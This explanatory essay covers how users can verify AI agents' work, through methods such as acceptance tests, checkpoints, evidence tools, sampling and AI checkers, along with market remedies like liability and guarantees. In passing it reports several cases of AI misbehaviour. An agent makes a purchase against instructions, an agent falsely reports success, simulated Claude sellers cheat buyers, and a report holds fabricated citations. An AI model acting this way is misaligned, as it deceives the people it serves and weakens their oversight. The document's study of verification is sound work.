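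More trials can also strengthen a wrong conclusion if one agent's errors are harder to notice. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and the user catches 90% of its errors, while another is right 80% of the time and the user catches only 20% of its errors. Over many trials, the first will appear to be right 91% of the time and the second 96%, so the worse agent will look better. This is most likely for the third question, where a missing security check is much harder to notice than a crash.

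The detection rate for the fourth question is close to zero. If Maya would notice one poor price in a hundred, then even after 300 sales without a complaint, every item could have sold for less than it should have.

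## Ways of making results easier to check

A user who catches more of an agent's errors gets better results and a more accurate record of how good the agent is. Some methods help users catch more errors, and others help them catch the same errors faster. Several work only if the user chooses them before the agent starts.

| Method | What it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Write the test first | A user who can say in advance what counts as success | Conditions nobody thought of |
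| Split the task | Parts that someone can check separately | Parts that are right but don't fit together |
| Check at chosen points during the task | A user who is available while the agent works | Errors the user looks at but doesn't notice |
| Attach evidence to the answer | A record of what the agent looked at | Anything the agent never looked at |
| Link the records of a purchase | Companies that use a common reference | Purchases within the rules that were poor value |
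| Check a random sample | Many similar items | Rare but serious errors |
| Use two checkers | People or systems that work separately | Errors that neither can see |
| Use an AI checker | Access to the result, beyond the agent's account of it | Mistakes that agent and checker share |

### Writing the test before the work

An acceptance test is a condition that the user sets before the work starts and that the result must meet. The shop owner who wants 10% off orders over £100 could write down four orders with the right totals: £50 stays at £50, £100 stays at £100, £110 comes to £99, and £200 comes to £180. This takes a few minutes and makes the owner decide what should happen at exactly £100. If the agent misreads the rule as "£100 or more", the second order will come to £90 instead of £100. A test the agent wrote for itself would probably contain the same misreading.

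People also find it harder to judge a result fairly once they have seen it. A charity with older flats may read a polished thirty-page report on heat pumps without noticing that the report doesn't cover buildings like its own. The charity is more likely to notice if it wrote down beforehand that the report must include at least two trials in older flats.

An acceptance test can rely on a person's judgment instead of a program. Wang and colleagues argue that software tests can suit non-technical users poorly, and that testing every output creates work many tasks don't justify. They want agents to present evidence that people can judge directly, such as visual previews and interactive summaries. A preview is enough for a party invitation, but a preview of the shop's checkout page won't show what happens to a £100 order.

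The agent can tailor its work to a test it has seen, so the owner might hold back two of the four orders and try them at the end. Each held-back order works as a check only once, because after the owner reports a failure, the agent can tailor its work to that order too.

### Splitting the work

Tomašev and colleagues propose "contract-first decomposition," which means splitting a task until someone can check each piece. The agreement for each piece states what the piece must achieve and how someone will verify it, and payment is released when the piece passes the check.

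The charity could split its heat pump question into four tasks. One agent lists the published trials, and an engineer checks whether any she knows of are missing. A second agent copies each trial's main result along with the sentence it comes from, so that anyone can compare the two. A third enters the costs in a spreadsheet that does the calculations. The trustees then make the recommendation themselves, because checking someone else's would take them about as long as making their own.

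Splitting a task into pieces lets the user find errors while they are small. Suppose a task has 20 pieces and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time. The chance that all 20 are right is only 36%. If the user catches four in five of the wrong pieces and the agent then corrects them, that chance rises to 82%.

But the whole can be wrong even when every piece is right. Suppose one agent books a flight to Tokyo that lands at 23:30, and another books a hotel whose reception closes at 22:00. The flight is on the right day and within budget, and the hotel is in the right district at a good price. Both bookings pass their own checks, but the traveller can't get into the hotel. The charity's report could go wrong in the same way if the spreadsheet applied a correct 20% cut in heating bills to a correct figure for a flat's energy use, since bills and energy use can fall by different amounts.

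The list of pieces may also be incomplete. If nobody put the transit visa on it, checking each piece won't reveal that the visa is missing. The best choice for each piece may not give the best combination, since the cheapest flight might land at an airport with an expensive train into the city. So somebody has to check the whole as well, for example by going through the trip hour by hour.

For small jobs, agreeing on the pieces and their checks can take more effort than the job is worth, and Tomašev and colleagues expect short, predictable, low-stakes tasks to skip the process. Splitting a job also does little to help users check a result like the price of Maya's bicycle, because a price has no smaller parts that are easier to compare with what another agent would have got. Tomašev and colleagues haven't tested their proposed design.

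### Checking at chosen points during the task

Most agents finish the whole task before showing the user the result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied whether it would be better for agents to ask the user to confirm the work along the way. They first watched eight people supervise three existing agents on five tasks, such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight were unhappy with checking only at the end.

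The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent described and what it did. During one trip, the log recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. Participants missed an error in 5 of the 40 trials.

Participants usually followed the same routine. They looked at the final screen, and if something was wrong, they went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first bad one. They told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid everything from that point. Zhou and colleagues turned this routine into a model that decides when to ask for confirmation. For each possible next checkpoint, it calculates

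expected time = time to confirm + P(no error so far) × time for the rest of the task + Σ P(first error at step m) × (time to find it + time to correct it + time to redo the work + time for the rest of the task)

P stands for probability, and the sum runs over the steps since the last check. A program works backwards from the end of the task to pick the checkpoints that give the lowest expected time.

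The time saved by an early check depends on where the error occurs. Suppose a task has 16 steps that take the agent 10 seconds each, and step 2 goes wrong. A user who checks only at the end has to wait 150 seconds while the agent redoes 15 steps. A check after step 4 would cut this to 3 steps, or 30 seconds. If step 15 goes wrong instead, the early check saves nothing.

The value of a check therefore depends on how reliable the agent is. In the same task, a check halfway through avoids 80 seconds of wasted work whenever the first half contains an error. If the agent gets each step right 93% of the time, the first half contains an error in 44% of tasks, so the check saves about 35 seconds on average. At 99% per step, it saves about 6 seconds, which may be less than the check takes.

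In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents on online shopping, image editing and a cooking video game. Each person supervised every kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Most trials contained one error, copied from a real agent failure. In the model's calculations, the simulated agents got 87.5% to 93% of steps right, so they would finish a whole task without an error only about a third of the time.

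Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's intermediate checkpoints and 265 seconds with a single check at the end, a saving of 13.5%. The checkpoints saved participants about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but tasks took 4.5% longer when it came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checkpoints and 7 preferred the single check.

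The saving may be smaller in ordinary use. Participants stayed at the screen throughout and spent about 78% of their time waiting for the agent. Someone who delegates a task to do something else will mind the agent's wasted work less and interruptions more. Agents that make fewer errors also need fewer checkpoints.

The model assumes that when a user confirms a step, that step and every earlier one are correct. If the user has missed an error, a checkpoint can do harm, because the user won't look at those steps again. The model also counts only time, so it would treat an email to the wrong person as a few seconds of repeated work. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could always require confirmation before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

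### Evidence attached to the answer

A user who was away while the agent worked needs a quick way to see how it reached its answer. For example, an agent may report that the cheapest student apartment in Detroit is at 10 Ferris St. and link to the listings site, but the link may open the site without the location, student filter and sort order the agent used. A full log would include these settings, but the user would have to find them among failed clicks and abandoned searches.

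In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 recorded tasks to measure how much of such a log helps to explain the answer. The agents took about 12 steps and visited about five web pages per task, but only about three of those steps and two of those pages helped.

HANSEL is a tool that finds those pages for the user. A language model reads the log, picks out the pages the answer depended on, and marks the important details. HANSEL then opens each page live, restores the agent's filters, search terms and scroll position, and highlights the details in red. In one case, the agent had searched in Highland Park instead of Detroit. The user could see the wrong location in red, correct it on the page, and get the right result without resetting the other filters.

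HANSEL selects pages fairly accurately. About 80% of the pages it picked were ones the researchers had also marked as evidence, and it found about 86% of all the pages they had marked.

Fourteen people from a university then each checked eight answers from a web agent, four correct and four wrong, with up to five minutes per answer. They used HANSEL for half of the answers and an ordinary chat window, with the agent's answer and links to its sources, for the other half. Both versions included the step-by-step log, and participants could search the web. They submitted the agent's answer if they thought it was right and their own if they didn't.

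| | With HANSEL | With source links |
|---|---|---|
| Average time, where the final answer was correct | 130 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Effort, from 1 to 7 | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| Final answer correct when the agent was right | 27 of 28 | 25 of 28 |
| Final answer correct when the agent was wrong | 19 of 28 | 17 of 28 |
| Confidence in the final answer, from 1 to 7 | 6.05 | 4.82 |

HANSEL clearly saved time and effort, and in half of the trials with correct final answers, participants finished without leaving the tool. With source links, they often repeated the agent's search. The evidence that HANSEL made people more accurate is weak. Overall accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% without it, a difference of four trials that could easily be chance.

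Confidence rose much more clearly than accuracy. Participants using HANSEL still submitted a wrong answer in about a third of the trials in which the agent was wrong. Zhang and colleagues saw some of them check only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, not whether those steps were right. Neatly presented evidence could therefore add to the misplaced trust that users develop when they don't notice an agent's errors.

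HANSEL can show only what the agent looked at, so its evidence wouldn't reveal a cheaper apartment on a site the agent didn't visit. But missing evidence can also be a warning. One agent, asked to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia, answered from general knowledge without looking anything up. HANSEL would have no pages to show for that answer.

The tasks in the study all had definite answers, a researcher was present, and participants knew they were supposed to find errors. People checking a restaurant recommendation at home would probably be less careful. For such choices, Zhang and colleagues suggest showing the alternatives the agent considered and the points at which it chose between them. This would let users make some of the comparisons they miss when an agent shops for them, although the agent would still decide which alternatives to consider.

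### Linking an instruction to a purchase

Accurate records may not settle a dispute over what an agent did. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, but the agent buys it. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the AI company's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be correct, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

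Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, lists five things that would connect them:

1. A signed record ties the user's account, the particular agent and the task together.
2. The record includes limits for that task, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", which the user approves before the agent starts.
3. A reference number for the task travels with every request and appears in each company's records.
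4. The retailer checks each order against the limits before accepting it.
5. Anyone who alters a record later leaves a trace.

With these in place, the retailer would have refused the order for the shirt. The user would get a plain-language receipt showing that the agent had tried to buy something and the retailer had blocked it. The user's main job would be to read the limits before approving them, in case the agent's software had translated "find me a shirt" into permission to buy one.

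Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates records of the limits a user approved and the information each company received. According to Luitel, the protocol doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. A US Senate bill from July 2026, the AI AGENT Act, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, but it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. The US standards agency NIST is working on proof of agents' identity and authority, and plans to begin with agents inside a single organisation.

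The proposal depends on every company in the chain taking part. It also covers only whether the agent followed its instructions. If the user had allowed a purchase of up to $30, the records would show that a $29 shirt was within the limit, but not that the same shirt was on sale elsewhere for $22.

### Checking a random sample

When a result consists of many similar items, the user can check a few and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose an agent sorts 600 of a shop's past transactions into categories, and the owner needs three minutes to check each one. Checking them all would take 30 hours, so the owner checks a random 60 in three hours and finds no errors.

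If a random sample of 60 results from a set of 600 contains no errors, the 3 ÷ n rule gives an upper limit of about 5% on the error rate, or 30 errors in the full set. The exact limit is slightly lower, at about 28 errors, because the sample covers a tenth of the items. With 28 errors in the set, a random sample of 60 would miss them all only about one time in twenty.

The owner can therefore be fairly confident that most of the work is sound. But if only three of the 600 are wrong, the sample will miss all three about 73% of the time. That is acceptable if each error puts a £15 receipt in the wrong category, but not if one of them is a £20,000 payment to the wrong supplier. To avoid this, the owner can check every large transaction and sample the rest. If 20 transactions are over £1,000, checking all of those and a random 40 of the others takes the same three hours. If all 60 are correct,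 there could still be about 40 errors among the smaller transactions, but none among the large ones.

The user should draw the sample at random rather than let the agent choose it. Checking only the first 60 items could miss errors, because those items might be the easiest and an agent may lose track of its instructions towards the end of a long job. The user can draw a random sample in a minute by giving each row of a spreadsheet a random number and sorting by it.

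If the owner checks a random sample of 60 items from a set of 600 and finds three errors, the best estimate is about 30 errors in the whole set, although anything from fewer than 10 to about 80 is plausible. Correcting only those three would leave about 27. The owner should send the whole batch back and then check a new sample, because the agent may have corrected only the items the owner mentioned.

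An owner who notices only half of the errors in the items they check could find nothing wrong even if the 600 items contained nearly 60 errors.

### Two checkers working separately

A second checker can catch errors that the first one missed, and comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many errors both missed. The method is called capture–recapture, and it works for errors as it did for studies missing from two literature searches. Suppose two people read the same report without talking to each other. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists:

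estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Between them, the two people found 16 different errors, so about four remain.

As with the searches, the estimate is too low when both readers miss the same errors. Suppose the report contains 40 errors. Twenty are ordinary slips, such as wrong dates, and the other 20 are mistakes in building physics that neither reader knows enough to notice. The readers could find 12 and 10 of the ordinary slips, with 6 in common. The estimate would again be 20 errors with four unfound, but 24 would remain, including all 20 building physics mistakes.

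Smaller differences in how hard errors are to spot also lower the estimate, because both readers tend to find the same obvious ones. If the readers had 8 errors in common, the estimate would be 15 in total, with only one left to find. If they found exactly the same errors, the formula would imply that they had found them all.

The estimate can also be too high if one reader concentrates on the figures and the other on the sources, because their lists will overlap very little. False alarms have a similar effect because they rarely appear on both lists, so the readers should agree on which errors are real before they count. With lists this short, chance matters too, since an overlap of 5 would give an estimate of 24 and an overlap of 7 would give 17.

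Treating the estimate as a rough minimum is safer. Two readers with different skills, such as an engineer and an accountant, will usually find more errors between them than two engineers would, although the formula works less well for such a pair.

### AI systems as checkers

Asking an AI system to check a report is easier for most users than finding two experts to read it, and the agent may already have checked its own work. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) examined ten agents that work by typing commands into a computer. After reaching a complete solution, they tried to verify it more than 99% of the time. When a check showed an error, the error was real about 93% of the time. But many wrong solutions passed, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they had correctly detected. Users should therefore take an agent's warnings about its own work seriously,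 but give much less weight to its assurances that the work is correct.

A separate checker can look for evidence beyond what the agent reports. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built one, *VeriCUA*, for agents that operate phones and computers. After the agent finishes, VeriCUA identifies the device's apps, folders and databases. It then turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements and chooses how to check each one, for example by taking a screenshot, opening a file or searching a database.

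VeriCUA uses fixed rules to decide what counts as evidence. The agent's statement that it finished can suggest where to look, but it can't satisfy a requirement. VeriCUA passes a requirement only if it finds support in something that lasts, such as a saved file, and fails one only if two separate checks contradict it. It gives no verdict if it can't settle a requirement that matters and none has failed, or if repeated checks of the same result lead to different verdicts.

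In one test, an agent told to take one video recorded three and reported success. Two automatic checkers passed the result, but a third, VeriCUA, counted the clips in the phone's stored media and rejected it. Under VeriCUA's instructions, "one video" means exactly one, and it must not add conditions that the user's request doesn't imply. It therefore mainly checks whether the agent did what the user asked, and would be less likely to catch problems the user forgot to mention.

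Sun and colleagues compared its verdicts with the official answers on phone tasks from AndroidWorld, desktop computer tasks from OSWorld, and scientific software tasks from ScienceBoard. They also tested a simpler AI checker that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot.

| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple checker: correct verdicts | 78.4% | 73.4% | 71.6% |
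| VeriCUA: correct verdicts, counting no verdict as "fail" | 90.5% | 79.5% | 86.4% |
| Failed results that the simple checker passed | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Failed results that VeriCUA passed | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Results on which VeriCUA gave a verdict | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| VeriCUA: correct when it gave a verdict | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

VeriCUA's passes were correct 91% of the time on AndroidWorld, 80% on OSWorld and 77% on ScienceBoard. The ScienceBoard figure is low even though VeriCUA passed few failed results, because the agent had succeeded at only 24% of the tasks. As with software tests, a pass is less reliable when most of the work is wrong. VeriCUA may have made fewer mistakes than these figures suggest, because Sun and colleagues think the official answers were wrong for about 18 of the 28 failed OSWorld results that it passed.

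Much of VeriCUA's success depends on what it can read. On AndroidWorld, it gave a verdict on 45% of results when it could only see the screen, compared with 82% when it could also read files and databases. It wrongly approved the same number of failed results either way. In the full tests, it could read everything on the phone that the official checker could. A traveller's AI checker can't read an airline's database, so it would be closer to the screen-only version.

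VeriCUA is also slower than simpler methods. On AndroidWorld, a check took about 97 seconds, compared with 60 seconds for a program that an AI system wrote to check each task. Sun and colleagues think it suits selecting training data better than interactive use. A better model can also partly make up for a simpler method. On 1,019 recorded tasks, VeriCUA running on Gemini 3 Flash judged 87.2% correctly, while Claude Opus 4.8 judged 89.7% correctly by looking at each recording once.

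### When agent and checker share errors

The most important objection to AI checkers is that they may make the same mistakes as the agents they check. An AI checker lowers the cost of verification, so Catalini and colleagues revise their formula for it:

cost to verify = the smaller of the human's cost and the AI checker's cost

Using AI to check an agent's work gets cheaper as computing power grows, so more tasks appear affordable to verify. But if the checker misses the errors the agent tends to make, the share of tasks actually verified can fall while the measured share looks stable. In *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article for MIT's business school, Murray reports that the researchers call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut".

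If an agent gets 20% of its results wrong and a checker catches 80% of the errors that people planted in a test, the user would expect 4% of all results to be wrong and pass unnoticed. But if half of the agent's own errors come from a misunderstanding that the checker shares, the checker would catch none of those and 80% of the rest. Then 12% of all results would be wrong and pass unnoticed, three times the expected share.

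Catalini and colleagues include a factor for this effect in their model but don't estimate its size. The VeriCUA tests offer some indirect evidence. In the comparisons on phones and computers, the agent and the checker both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, and VeriCUA still rejected about 80% of the agent's false claims of success. So a checker can catch many of its own model's errors, at least when it can look up the answer in a file. Sun and colleagues also tested VeriCUA on recordings of web tasks by three models. Its verdicts were correct for 83.8% of the recordings by Gemini 3 Flash, 84.3% by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 79.9% by Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it was not noticeably worse at judging its own model's work. This is a weak test because the figures don't show separately how many failed results it passed.

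Repeating a check with the same system adds little if it makes the same errors each time. Sun and colleagues found that running VeriCUA several times in the same way and combining the verdicts improved results modestly. Results improved more when one run used a different kind of evidence, such as screenshots instead of stored data.

*VeriHarness* (2026) reports errors that survived repeated attempts. Claude Opus 4.8 tried each task ten times, and a "challenger" then tested claims on which all ten attempts agreed. The challenger upheld some claims that were wrong. Some of these claims concerned the right quantity but used the wrong definition, period or version of the source. For example, if all ten attempts report a company's sales for the calendar year when the user needs the financial year, a checker that looks up the figure will find it in the source and approve it.

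The same problem affects panels of AI judges. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites research that found correlated errors in such panels, partly because the judges had learned similar habits in training. That research expressed the effect as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth, for which a common formula is

independent judges = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × correlation)

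When the correlation between judges is 0.3, ten judges provide about as much evidence as 2.7 independent ones, so ten approvals can look like much stronger evidence than they are.

People can share errors with AI checkers as well, as the specialists in the DeepFact study did on some claims.

Having an AI from a different developer check the work may help. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), an economist had Claude propose theoretical results and OpenAI's Codex try to break them. Codex found three false claims that would otherwise have appeared as theorems. One was that a grading scheme never changes students' incentives, which Codex refuted with a small counterexample. The economist points out that one case can't show how often this works. But the instruction to break the results was useful because a person can confirm a counterexample much more easily than a verdict that a proof looks sound.

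A user can plant errors to measure some of what an AI checker misses. For example, a shop owner could change ten entries in a copy of the books and count how many the checker reports. This works best for slips such as a wrong amount or a missing payment. It is less useful for measuring shared misunderstandings, because an owner who knew which ones to plant would already know to look for them.

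## What people rely on when a result cannot be checked

People were paying for services they couldn't judge long before AI agents existed. Markets for car repairs and medical treatment survive, though with a good deal of waste. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. They also cite an American survey that estimated more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. Both figures are decades old.

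### What keeps a mechanic honest

A mechanic can cheat by doing too small a repair, doing a larger one than the car needs, or charging for a large repair after doing a small one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that competition can remove the harm from all three under certain conditions. Customers must be equally likely to need the large repair and place the same value on a working car. They must have the repair done by whichever mechanic diagnoses the fault. They also need either proof of which repair they got or a rule that makes the mechanic liable if the repair is insufficient.

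Numbers from later experiments illustrate how the safeguards work. A small repair costs the mechanic 2 and a large one 6. A working car is worth 10 to the customer, and half of all cars need the large repair.

Proof of service, such as letting the customer see the replaced part, stops a mechanic from billing for work that never happened, but the mechanic could still choose the wrong repair. Customers can tell from the prices whether the mechanic has a reason to do so. A mechanic who charges 4 for the small repair and 7 for the large one earns 2 on the first and 1 on the second, so always doing the small one is more profitable. At prices of 3 and 7, the mechanic earns 1 either way and has no reason to mislead anyone. Customers who understand this go to the mechanic who earns the same on both repairs, and competition drives out the others.

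**Liability.** A mechanic who must leave the car working may still do a small repair and bill for a large one. Customers expect this, so they compare only the higher price, which competition pushes down to 5 and which is in effect a flat fee. Every car gets fixed and nobody wastes parts, even though the bill may be false.

Customers can compare a repair bill with the standard times that trade bodies publish for common repairs. Some countries separate doctors from pharmacies, so that a doctor earns nothing from prescribing more drugs. Users of agents can similarly avoid an agent that recommends hotels if its maker collects a commission from those hotels.

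### Where the remedy fails for agents

The liability rule works in the model because customers always notice when they got too little, even though they can't tell whether they paid for a larger repair than they needed. A car that needed the large repair and got the small one still doesn't run. But a charity doesn't notice when its research report omits a decisive trial, so it can't hold the seller liable for the omission.

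Proof of service is also weak. A log may show that an agent opened 40 pages, but the agent's own software often keeps the log, and the agent may not have understood what it opened. Buyers also can't infer anything from a vendor's prices unless they know what careful work costs the vendor. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call such knowledge a very strong assumption even for ordinary repairs.

Another difficulty is that the model assumes sellers always know the right answer, though they may hide it, whereas an AI agent can be wrong. The model also deliberately ignores differences in ability and effort. Equal margins would remove the vendor's motive to cheat but would not make the agent better at the task.

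Most of these problems disappear for a flight booking, which the traveller can compare with the request.

### Language models as buyers and sellers

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) simulated this kind of market with four sellers and four buyers, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The sellers posted prices, and each buyer either chose a seller or stayed out and earned a guaranteed 1.6. Erlei varied the market rules and the sellers' instructions. Some sellers were given no aim, while others were told to maximise their own earnings, be fair, or maximise the combined earnings of buyer and seller. Erlei ran 40 markets for each combination of rules and instructions, and also ran the game with people.

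In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the simulations with GPT-5.1, using 50 markets for each combination. The table shows how many buyers approached a seller when they met only once.

| Buyers and sellers | No rules | Proof of service | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.1 | 0% under three instructions, nearly 100% under the fourth | 0% under two instructions, 100% under two | 100% |
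| People and people | 66% | About 66% | 78% |

The Claude buyers mostly had good reason to stay out of the market, because prices were high and sellers with no stated aim tended to cheat. But they also avoided the sellers that had to maximise total earnings, which offered equal margins and would have treated them honestly. People did better without a liability rule because they trusted more and cheated less. About 30% of the human sellers planned to cheat at least one of their four customers.

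GPT-5.1 buyers seemed to respond to low prices and ignore the incentives those prices gave sellers. Under proof of service, sellers with no stated aim charged an average of 4 for the small repair and 7 for the large one, which gave them a reason always to do the small repair. Every buyer bought anyway. Sellers told to maximise their own earnings charged 5 and 9, with equal margins, and nobody bought. Both groups of sellers planned to cheat, so the buyers who refused made the right decision, but not for the reason the theory gives.

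Erlei then let people buy from Claude sellers. Without rules, 44% to 50% did, compared with 66% who bought from human sellers. One version of Claude had first seen 300 records of trading between people. Under proof of service, it set equal margins, which should identify an honest seller and which many honest human sellers had used. These prices attracted about two-thirds of people. Claude then dishonestly supplied the small repair every time.

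Liability ensured sufficient service but not a good price. With liability, people were as willing to buy from Claude as from other people, but they got a worse deal. The untrained Claude charged 8, and the four Claude sellers in a market together earned about 12.4, compared with 5.2 for human sellers.

Telling buyers the aim of the seller's model also changed their behaviour. In another experiment, human sellers could let Claude set their prices and choose their repairs, and pick its aim. Without any rules, 80% of buyers bought when they could see the chosen aim, compared with 66% when they couldn't. Among those who bought, the share that chose a model working only for the seller fell from 53% to 11%. When every model had that aim, revealing it reduced buying from 70% to 56%.

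The buyers in this experiment could rely on the disclosure because the researchers controlled it. A claim on a vendor's website has no such guarantee, and Erlei suggests that regulation may be necessary to make disclosures credible. Even when the stated aim is true, a model may not act on it. In the simulations with proof of service, Claude sellers told to care only about fairness still did too small a repair about half the time.

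Both models are now old, and the game is much simpler than real delegation. Liability brought buyers in for every model, for every instruction and for people. It is also the safeguard that depends most on somebody noticing the failure.

### Paying only for results

A buyer who can't judge the work in advance may prefer to pay only if it succeeds. Intercom, which makes a customer-service agent called Fin, charged businesses 99 cents per resolved conversation in 2025 and used its own software to count the resolutions. Under its published terms, a conversation counted as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left after the agent's last answer without asking for more help.

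The second half of that definition includes customers who gave up. Imagine 100 conversations in which 30 customers confirm that they got an answer, 40 leave without replying, and 30 ask for a person. The business pays $69.30 for 70 resolutions. If 15 of the silent customers left in frustration, the agent solved only 55 problems, at $1.26 each. The business can get a better count by checking which customers write again about the same problem within a week, though this will miss those who took their business elsewhere.

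The definition also affects the vendor's incentives. A vendor that is paid when customers don't reply has less reason to make it easy to reach a person. If a business pays only for confirmed answers, the vendor goes unpaid for some good work, because many satisfied customers never confirm.

Paying by result works well when the first two of the four questions, whether the task was done and whether it meets the request, are enough to judge the outcome. Delivering a parcel and changing an address are examples. It works less well when the third question also matters. If an agent tells a customer, against the shop's policy, that the shop will take back worn shoes, the customer leaves happy and the conversation counts as resolved. The shop then pays 99 cents for the answer and also loses the price of the shoes.

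Finding out how many outcomes an agent caused requires a comparison that the vendor's bill doesn't contain. Suppose a vendor charges for every cancellation its agent prevents. If 1,000 customers ask to cancel and 400 stay after talking to the agent, the vendor bills for 400, though some of them would have stayed anyway. To estimate how many, the business can send another 1,000 customers who ask to cancel, chosen at random, straight to the ordinary cancellation page. If 320 of them stay, the agent made a difference to only about 80.

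A commission can improve the vendor's incentives even when the user can't check the result. If the vendor of Maya's agent earned 20% of anything above her £40 minimum for the bicycle, it would gain from building an agent that bargains well, though Maya still wouldn't know whether £55 was a good price. The vendor would also do better to stop bargaining once its costs exceeded its share of the gain. For example, if further bargaining would raise the price by £20 but cost the vendor £5 in computing, its share would be only £4.

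### Guarantees and insurance

Under a guarantee, the vendor bears the cost when a result is wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect these "indemnified outcomes" to become the main thing that AI companies sell. They argue that as the work itself gets cheap, firms will compete on their ability to guarantee it. They suggest charging for each use plus a liability premium that is higher for tasks that are harder to check. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026) describes this as a move from software-as-a-service to "liability-as-a-service".

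Insurers can take on some of the risk, but they need to see how the agent behaves, because past claims are a poor guide to a system that changes every few months. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies either to insure their own agents or to share their records with an insurer. They cite ElevenLabs, which launched an insured voice agent in February 2026 after a certification process that tested it with simulated attacks.

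A guarantee can also help a buyer choose. A vendor whose agent often fails would lose money by promising full compensation, so the offer is some evidence of quality. Mittal (2026) similarly argues in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* that, when agents hire other agents, exaggerating an agent's ability becomes unprofitable once the cost of keeping up the pretence, including penalties, exceeds the gain. This theoretical argument assumes that somebody eventually exposes the exaggeration.

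A guarantee compensates users only for the errors they notice. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its tasks wrong, each error costs the user £500, and the user notices one error in five. The average loss is £50 per task, but a guarantee of full compensation pays only £10, and the user bears the other £40 without knowing it. The provider can therefore pay less compensation by making errors harder to notice, as well as by making fewer of them. Training on people's approval creates a similar incentive.

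Insurance premiums based on claims can even favour the worse agent:

| | Wrong results per 100 tasks | Share users notice | Claims per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| Agent B | 20 | 10% | 2.0 |

An insurer that sees only claims would charge less for Agent B, even though it makes almost seven times as many errors. The insurer's prices would be distorted in the same way as users' own records.

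Catalini and colleagues note that harm from agents is often delayed and spread over many people, so companies tend to discount it. They want strict liability, compulsory insurance and audit trails to make the companies pay. These measures help when the harm eventually surfaces, as it might when a break-in exposes a faulty login page, but they do less for a charity that never learns about the missing trial.

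Random audits could partly make up for users' inability to check results. Suppose an independent auditor checks one result in 20 and catches every error in the results it checks. If the vendor pays 20 times the loss for each error found, its average penalty equals the users' full loss, even if the users notice nothing. If the auditor catches only half the errors, the penalty would need to be 40 times the loss, and a few such penalties could bankrupt a small vendor. Audits also work only when the auditor can judge the result. An auditor can find a missing trial, but can't find out what another agent would have got for Maya's bicycle.

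Price-match promises have the same weakness on a smaller scale. A travel agent may promise to refund the difference if a customer finds a cheaper fare, but only customers who repeat the search can claim the refund.

### A professional's signature

Someone with a licence, a reputation and insurance can take responsibility for an agent's work. A shop owner might have an accountant approve the books an agent has kept, which gives the owner a second check and someone to hold responsible if the accounts are wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect many experts to work this way, and argue that the experts' fees will cover accepting responsibility as well as time spent inspecting.

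An accountant who receives £100 to approve accounts that would take ten hours to check properly has a strong reason to skim them, especially if most errors are never discovered. Professional firms also often limit their liability by contract. The business owner should therefore ask which records the accountant compared and how much the accountant would pay if the accounts were wrong.

### The Deloitte refund

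Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations relied on a well-known firm's name in much the same way. It commissioned Deloitte Australia to review a computer system used to enforce welfare rules, under a contract worth about A$440,000. The report, which the department published in July 2025, cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A revised version disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model. The public account doesn't describe an agent doing the whole job, but the department, like a user who delegates work to an agent, received a long report that it hadn't researched itself.

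The Associated Press reported in October 2025 that Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, had found up to 20 errors in Deloitte's report and alerted the media. The first he noticed was a book attributed to a colleague. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. Deloitte's own checks had not caught the errors, and the department had accepted the report with them in it.

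Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of the contract. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed, while one senator argued that Deloitte should return the whole fee. The refund does not measure any harm or show whether the recommendations were right.

False references are among the easiest errors to check for, yet these came to light only because the department published the report and a specialist, Rudge, happened to read it. A client who can't check a report can improve the odds of finding errors by publishing it, or by sending it to a few specialists before making the last payment. The contract can also state what the client gets back if someone later finds false evidence, and how long that promise lasts.

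### Ratings and reputation

Ratings work when customers can tell whether the service succeeded. Erlei cites a field experiment on repair services in which online ratings improved outcomes, but customers' ability to diagnose the fault themselves did not. Customers can leave a useful review of a computer repair because they know whether the computer starts. Ratings are less useful for research reports, because a customer will probably give five stars to one that is fluent but incomplete.

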